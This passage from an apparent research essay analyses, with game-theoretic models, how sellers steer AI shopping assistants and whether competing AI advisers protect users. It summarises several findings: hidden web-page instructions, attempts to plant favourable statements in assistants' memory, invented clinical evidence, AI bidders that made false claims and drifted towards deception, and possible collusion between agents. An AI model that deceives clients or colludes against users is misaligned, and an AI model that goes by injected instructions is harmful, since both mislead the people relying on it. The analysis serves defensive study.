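With ten sellers, each gets only a tenth of the market when all hold back, so a lone attacker has more to gain. If attacks again succeed 80% of the time and cost 0.02, and the market halves only when every attack succeeds, the threshold rises from 0.68 to 0.97. If the market halves whenever two or more attacks succeed, the threshold is still 0.91. These figures correct Hu's formula for many sellers, which wrongly gives an attacker a share of the market even when only other sellers' attacks succeed.

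Hu is more hopeful about markets where many sellers already attack. Each additional attacker leaves less for the others to gain, which makes restraint easier to sustain. We think this is little comfort, because most of the restraint is gone by then.

Differences between sellers can also prevent restraint. Suppose one seller's attacks succeed 80% of the time and the other's 40%, with the same costs as before. The stronger seller expects 0.60 a month if both attack every month and 0.50 if both hold back, so the weaker seller cannot deter it by threatening to retaliate. Like the stronger rival in a contest, the stronger seller has no reason to support a ban.

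### Can sellers see each other's attacks?

Hu assumes that each seller learns at the end of every round whether the other attacked. Hu calls this a simplification and the most favorable case for restraint, since real sellers see only public signs such as their ranking, citations and visitor numbers.

Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* names two services, Profound and Peec, that track how AI answers present a brand. These services can show a seller that its brand has slipped, but the cause could be an attack, a better rival product or an update to the model. A seller can also check the code of a rival's page for hidden text, but the rival may have put its material elsewhere, for example by paying for posts on forums and review sites.

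Nestaas and colleagues tested attacks from unrelated pages. On Bing, such a page could get one invented news provider promoted and the others left out. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks on products. In 80% of the successful attacks from unrelated pages, Bing did not mention the page that carried the attack.

If retaliation is permanent, a single mistaken suspicion ends restraint for good. Suppose ordinary changes in the model make one seller wrongly suspect the other in 10% of months. Restraint will then last only ten months on average, even if neither seller attacks first. Sellers can wait for better evidence before retaliating, but then more real attacks will go unpunished.

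A seller can also report suspected attacks to the search company, which can punish the offender without starting a wider conflict. Google's definition of search spam now includes attempts to manipulate AI answers. PPC Land (2026) dates this wording to 15 May 2026 and notes that it clarified existing rules instead of adding new ones. Google invites people to report sites that break its rules, and those sites may appear lower in the results or not at all. In Hu's model, such penalties raise the cost of attacking, but only for sellers Google catches.

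### What have researchers found in real use?

Hidden instructions are already on the web, but few of them promote products. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some other sources for instructions to AI systems, and confirmed 15,387 of them. Only 1,521 were meant to manipulate a reputation. Of these, 1,040 promoted content or products, on just 35 hosts. Many of the others were meant to disrupt AI systems, protect content from them or detect bots. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers do not display.

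The instructions rarely worked. Across 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received pages as plain text. The rate was 0.2% to 1.1% when the input included the page's structure. These models were summarising pages, so the rates are not directly comparable with those from the 2024 shopping tests. Khodayari and colleagues found candidate instructions by searching for known types of wording, which would miss a fake review or an invented clinical trial.

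Some companies try to influence the assistant's later advice instead. Many assistants keep a memory of what a user has told them. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different attempts by 31 companies to add favourable statements about themselves to this memory. The companies hid the text in links, typically behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. All were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and free tools had made the trick as easy as installing a plugin. This suggests that manipulation costs sellers almost nothing, which is the case where partial defences help least in Hu's model.

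Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time. Its defences include filtering out known attacks, separating the user's instructions from outside content and letting users inspect the assistant's memory. In several cases, previously reported behaviour no longer occurred in its Copilot assistant.

Such defences may work less well against false information that contains no instructions. In another experiment by Chu and Hou, an invented brand competed with a real one whose product was identical. When the invented brand added made-up clinical evidence, the models chose it 73% of the time, compared with about 4% without it. A real improvement of about 0.17 stars in the customer rating would have had the same effect.

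The three models reacted differently when the claims became more extravagant. The share of trials in which GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand rose from 69% to 93%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 55% to 9%. A working search product could behave differently, because Chu and Hou gave the models the descriptions directly. When they added a simple search step that passed on only five of the ten products, the real brand often did not reach the model.

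Tests on working products have had mixed results. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but most of the other topics the researchers tried failed to appear. A made-up concept may be an easy case because nothing else on the web contradicts it. The same goes for the claim in BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*, in which a BBC reporter got chatbots to present him as a champion hot-dog eater among journalists. Promoting an unknown camera may be harder because it has to compete with thousands of genuine reviews.

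The trade in steering AI recommendations has continued in China despite public exposure. In March 2026, reports revealed that AI systems had recommended a smart bracelet that did not exist. Three months later, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that the publicity had made more people aware of the business. Many of the customers are small or new brands that AI systems would otherwise rarely mention. They pay for results they can check by asking the AI the same question before and after the service.

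Nestaas and colleagues explain why this problem is hard to solve technically. One proposed defence has a model read each source separately and then combines the answers, so that no single page has much influence. That can work for a factual question, where most sources should agree. How it would work for choosing a camera is less clear, since every seller's page recommends a different one.

### Who is the target, and whose utility falls?

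To apply Ward's definition, we have to decide whether the target is the model or its user. Either could be, because the seller changes what the model recommends and, through that, what the user buys.

The model's utility depends on what its designers reward. If its payoff is the value of the product to the user, the model loses whenever the user does, so it doesn't matter which of them we call the target. But if its payoff is the user's rating of its answer, the user can lose while the model loses nothing, because a user who never finds out about a better camera may give the answer full marks. If the model has no utility function, we cannot use the definition to classify the seller's influence on it. We think it is better to treat the user as the target and the model as the seller's means of reaching the user.

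The natural baseline is what the user would have bought if the seller's page had contained only accurate text. Suppose she would have bought a camera worth 10 to her, but the seller's hidden instruction gets her to buy one worth 7. She loses 3, so the seller has manipulated her. If the hidden instruction instead gets her to buy an obscure camera worth 12, she gains 2, so the seller has cooperated with her.

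In Chu and Hou's experiments with identical products, the user gets the same thing whichever brand the model picks. A seller who invents a clinical trial therefore neither manipulates nor helps her under the definition, though most people would object to the lie. The real brand loses sales but does not change its behaviour in response, so the seller has harmed it without manipulating it.

The definition can also miss harm when several sellers attack, as it did with the two swindlers after the same savings. Suppose two sellers of equally poor cameras each hide an instruction that is enough on its own to keep the best camera out of the AI's answer. Neither seller has lowered the user's utility, because the other's instruction would have excluded the best camera anyway, but she would have been better off if both had been honest.

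The user may eventually stop listening to the assistant. Suppose an honest assistant's recommendations would be worth 10 to her on average, and she could find products worth 6 by herself. Once manipulation lowers the average below 6, she does better without the assistant, but she is still 4 worse off than she would be with an honest one. Honest sellers lose too, because they can no longer reach her through the assistant.

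## Can competition between manipulators protect the target?

When sellers compete to steer an AI assistant, the user can end up with worse advice. Competition can also help the target, because a rival may gain by revealing what a manipulator would rather hide. Courts rely on this when they hear from both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer.

Economists study this question with persuasion games. One or more senders choose what information to reveal, and a receiver who knows what each sender wants then decides what to do. The senders are the possible manipulators and the receiver is the target.

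### One prosecutor

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example with a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, but the judge does not know which. She gets a utility of 1 for each correct verdict, and the prosecutor gets 1 for each conviction. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report all the results honestly.

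| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best choice | 60 | 70 |

The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. An incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts in that case. She therefore convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

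The judge gets 70 of the 100 verdicts right, the same number as she would with no investigation. If the prosecutor had revealed everything, she would have got all 100 right, and the prosecutor would have won half as many convictions. The prosecutor therefore has a manipulation incentive under Ward's definition, despite never lying.

### A prosecutor and a defence lawyer

Now suppose a defence lawyer, who gets 1 for each acquittal, can run tests on the same defendants. The prosecutor has incriminated 60 of them, half of whom are guilty. The defence lawyer adds a test that proves one of them guilty and reveals nothing about the other 59. Only 29 of those 59 are guilty, so the judge acquits all 59.

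The prosecutor can respond with a further test, and so on. Whenever the judge is still unsure about a defendant, the side that is losing the verdict can gain by revealing more. So at equilibrium she knows who is guilty and gets every verdict right. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) proves that senders with exactly opposed interests reveal everything in every equilibrium if there are only two possibilities, such as guilt and innocence, and the senders care about the result. With more possibilities, the proof needs a further technical condition.

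Competition does not always have this effect. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) identify the condition under which senders, whatever their preferences, never reveal less at equilibrium than they would by colluding. Each sender must be able, by adding to what the others reveal, to produce any more informative result that the senders could produce together. The defence lawyer can do this because both sides can test the same defendants.

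The condition fails when the senders hold different pieces of the evidence. Suppose two companies jointly sell a drug. One has a list of the patients who took it, and the other has a list of the patients who recovered. Either list alone is useless to a doctor, but with both she can tell whether the drug works. She will not prescribe it without evidence. If the companies colluded, they would publish both lists and make money whenever the drug worked. If they act separately and one keeps its list secret, the other gains nothing by publishing. There is therefore an equilibrium in which both keep their lists secret and the doctor learns nothing.

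In an experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) compared a single sender with two competing senders. The competing senders revealed information publicly, one after the other, and together they revealed more than the single sender did.

### Several biased AI advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. In the paper's model, one user consults several AI advisers, each with its own aims. Each adviser's developer first commits to a policy, much as companies fix an AI model's weights before releasing it. The user learns how the advisers behave, talks to them and chooses an action. Everyone's utility depends on her action and on facts that the advisers know more about than she does.

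No adviser has to share the user's goals, but their biases have to cancel out, at least roughly, in some weighted average. Formally, there must be weights *wᵢ* of zero or more that add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*:

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *wₖUₖ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*.

Here *Uᵢ* is the utility of adviser *i*, *u* is the user's utility, and *ε* is the largest error the condition allows.

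Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose advisers all want good treatment but also favour their sponsors' drugs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of patients need drug A and 40% need drug B. The right drug is worth 10 to the doctor and the wrong one 4. Each adviser gets the doctor's utility, plus 4 if she prescribes its sponsor's drug and minus 4 if she prescribes the rival's.

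| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's utility | Adviser A's utility | Adviser B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| A | B | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| B | A | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| B | B | 10 | 6 | 14 |

In every row, the average of the advisers' utilities equals the doctor's, so *ε* is 0. Without useful advice, she prescribes A to everyone. The average utilities per patient are then:

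| | Doctor | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful advice | 7.6 | 11.6 | 3.6 |
| Best advice | 10 | 10.8 | 9.2 |

If adviser A had no rival, it would reveal nothing, because its utility would be 11.6 that way and 10.8 if it were honest. But adviser B can raise its own utility from 3.6 to 9.2 by telling the doctor what each patient needs.

The same reasoning rules out every other way of misleading her. If she gets less than 10, the advisers' average is also less than 10, so at least one adviser gets less than it would if she had the best advice. That adviser would gain by telling her everything. No adviser can gain by switching at an equilibrium, so she must get 10.

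The general proof follows the same steps. Let *u*\* be the utility the user would get from an adviser that shared her goals, and suppose any adviser could give her *u*\* by copying that adviser's policy. At equilibrium, no adviser would gain by switching to that policy, so the weighted average of the advisers' utilities is at least as high as it would be under it. Apart from the constant, this average is within *ε* of the user's own utility in both cases. The constant cancels when the two cases are compared, so the user gets at least *u*\* − 2*ε* at equilibrium.

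The argument requires the advisers to respond to one another. In another example from Collina and colleagues, two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge's utility is the sum of the prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's. Each side chooses its evidence as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer chooses evidence that makes half of the guilty defendants indistinguishable from the innocent ones. The judge's average utility is 5/3, the same as if she had convicted everyone without any evidence. It would have been 2 if she had known the truth. So asking two AIs with opposite biases may not help if their developers ignored each other.

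### What the three theorems assume

Collina and colleagues prove three main results, all of which use the averaging condition:

- **The user consults every adviser and makes the best use of what she learns.** She gets within 2*ε* of what an adviser with her goals would give her, provided such an adviser could tell her enough to identify her best action.
- **The user follows fixed rules.** At each step she honestly reports how good she expects each action to be. At the end she chooses partly at random, with better-looking actions more likely. An adviser with her goals only has to help her estimate the value of each action. But her information and the advisers' must be substitutes, meaning roughly that each is less useful to someone who already has the other.
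- **The user tests every adviser, then consults only the best one.** She again gets within 2*ε* of what an adviser with her goals would give her. This result needs no further assumption about who knows what.

The second guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, with two actions and biases that cancel exactly, we calculate that the formula guarantees a loss below 0.2 only after more than 10²⁴ rounds of conversation. The loss in real conversations may be much smaller than the formula guarantees.

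The third result seems the most useful, because companies often try several AI products and then buy one. The result holds because an adviser that the user has not chosen still cares what she does, and can win her over by offering better advice. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, had already found that two senders can be enough to give the receiver full information when she listens to only one of them. Their result requires that the senders be unsure of each other's aims and that each have some chance of sharing the receiver's aims.

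### Do the biases of real models cancel out?

Collina and colleagues tested the averaging condition on three sets of data. In the first, GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 ethical scenarios. Its ratings under one prompt represented the user's, and those under 100 rewordings of that prompt represented the advisers'. In the second, they compared people's average ratings of films with the ratings a language model gave under 100 different prompts. In the third, they compared individual Americans' answers to opinion polls with the answers of nine language models.

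With all 100 advisers, the best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's for the ethical scenarios and about 71% lower for the films. In the polls, a weighted combination of models also came closer to people's answers than any single model did. But an unweighted average of the film ratings was less accurate than the best single adviser.

These results are encouraging, but they measure the average error, while the condition limits the largest error. A weighted average could be close to the user's utility on most questions and still be far from it on the question where a company has the most to gain.

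Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games in which the user chooses one of up to six advisers. Her utility never fell below the guaranteed level, and in most cases it rose considerably when a second adviser joined the first. These games represented the advisers as tables of payoffs, so they did not test persuasion by language models.

Real AI companies serve many people with different goals. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition can still protect every user if each company tailors its model to each user and a version of the averaging condition holds. If each company has to offer everyone the same model, there can be an equilibrium in which users learn almost nothing from the models. A company may hold back information that helps one user because the same information would lead another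 user to do something the company dislikes. But personalisation also has dangers. The chatbot that learned from user ratings used information about people to pick out the susceptible ones.

### Could the advisers collude?

The two drug advisers cannot both gain by agreeing to mislead the doctor. If each got more than it does when she has the best advice, their average would be above 10, and so would her utility, which is impossible. Meeting repeatedly does not help them either, because each can guarantee itself the honest payoff in any round by telling her the truth.

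Payments between the companies can change this if one has a stronger bias than the other. Suppose adviser A gains or loses 12 depending on which drug the doctor prescribes, while adviser B still gains or loses 4. The averaging condition holds exactly, with a weight of 1/4 on A and 3/4 on B. When a patient who needs B gets A instead, adviser A gains 18 and adviser B loses 14. If A's company pays B's company 16 to keep quiet, each side gains 2 overall and the doctor loses 6.

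AI agents may also learn to collude without an explicit agreement. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which language model agents did so when they met repeatedly in an auction.

### What if all the advisers share a bias?

Suppose that for some patients, no treatment is worth 10 to the doctor and either drug is worth 8. Both advisers get an extra 4 whenever she prescribes a drug. Their biases towards their own sponsors still cancel out, but their shared bias towards drugs does not. On average, they get 12 if one of these patients takes a drug and 10 otherwise. If the doctor would give each drug to half of these patients, neither adviser gains by telling her that they need no treatment.

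An adviser from another drug company would not solve this problem, but one from an insurer that pays for the drugs might, because that adviser would have the opposite bias.

Accidental errors in the advisers' utilities can cancel out if they are independent. Collina and colleagues derive a formula for how many advisers this takes. With ten actions and ten possible states of the world, 415 advisers are enough to give a 95% chance that the average of their utilities is within 0.1 of the user's for every action and state, on a scale from 0 to 1. But different companies may train their models on similar data, which can give the models the same errors, and adding more models does not remove an error they all share.

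### Can one honest adviser change the user's mind?

The core argument assumes that a single adviser can correct the user's decision by being honest. This assumption fails if each adviser knows only part of the truth, like the companies with separate lists of patients, or if the user follows the majority. If two of her three advisers mislead her in the same way, the third cannot change her decision by being honest, so it can be an equilibrium for all three to mislead her.

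The user also has to recognise good advice. In the drug example, suppose adviser B starts telling the truth, but the doctor recognises B's advice as honest only with probability *q* and otherwise goes on prescribing A to everyone. B then gains 5.6*q* per patient. If giving honest advice lowers B's payoff by 1 per patient, perhaps because B has to check medical records, B gains overall only if *q* is above about 18%.

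Someone who asks an AI how to invest a pension may not find out for 30 years whether the advice was good, whereas a doctor can at least see whether her patients recover.

### Sellers who only want to sell

The drug advisers care about patients as well as sales. Suppose instead that each gets 1 when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug and 0 otherwise. Any weighted average of their utilities is now the same whether the patient needs A or B, so it cannot match the doctor's utility. The best approximation is a constant 7, which is off by 3 in every case. The theorem then guarantees her only 10 − 6 = 4, which she would get even by always prescribing the wrong drug.

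Competition may still protect her for a different reason. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer in the first example also care only about winning, and together they reveal everything. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, study rivals who disclose information about the quality of their own proposals. Each reveals more as the number of rivals grows, and in the limit they reveal everything.

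These results assume that nobody can falsify evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can choose a misleading test but has to report its result. Advisers in the model by Collina and colleagues can say anything, but the user knows their policies and so knows how far to trust them. Real sellers can make up a clinical trial, and customers may believe it. A rival may then gain more by inventing its own trial than by telling the truth.

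### AI models competing for an audience

In El and Zou's experiment, simulated readers compared sales pitches but could not check most of the claims. The models wrote the pitches from real descriptions of electronic products and were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model still advertised a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention.

The readers preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to those of its untrained version about 56% of the time, and so did real people, who chose them in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so nearly all of its advantage must have come from something else, such as better writing. Training won the Qwen model almost no extra readers in the sales task, but raised its rate of misrepresentation from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%. Competition for approval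 did not keep the models honest, but these results do not show that dishonesty helped them win.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had models compete for a client's contract in 50 scenarios, with two bidders in each. Each bidder had a private description of its abilities, costs and deadlines. Six models took part, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said publicly. It also played an auditor, who compared the bidders' statements with their private descriptions.

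When the instructions did not mention deception, the models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round bids. Permission to deceive raised this to 90% to 98% but hardly changed how often they won. In a longer version, bidders could question each other and point out inconsistencies. They still made false claims in 80% to 92% of sessions when the instructions did not mention deception.

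We think this cross-examination did little because the bidders could not see each other's private descriptions, so a bidder who suspected a rival of lying could not prove it. In the persuasion game, by contrast, the defence lawyer can run new tests on the same defendants.

Ying and colleagues then had each model review a session and revise its own instructions. With deception allowed, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it made more false claims than before. Ying and colleagues report that models drifted towards deception even when nobody told them to favour it, and that deceptive strategies carried over to new tasks better than honest ones.

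Newer models also respond to such incentives. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models under four conditions that might encourage deception: pressure, incentive, opportunity and conflict. These conditions increased deception across models and types of task, even in models that otherwise seldom deceived. The study did not isolate the effect of rivalry, but rivals for a contract face at least two of these conditions, pressure and incentive.

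The client in the bidding experiment chose a winner and never saw the finished work, so bidders faced no penalty for a successful lie. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* proposes that marketplaces change the agents' incentives through reputation penalties. Such penalties may have to be large. Suppose a contract is worth 100 to the winner, lying raises the chance of winning from 12% to 56%, and clients later discover half of the lies that won a contract. Lying is then profitable unless the penalty for each discovered lie exceeds about 157, over one and a half times the contract's value.
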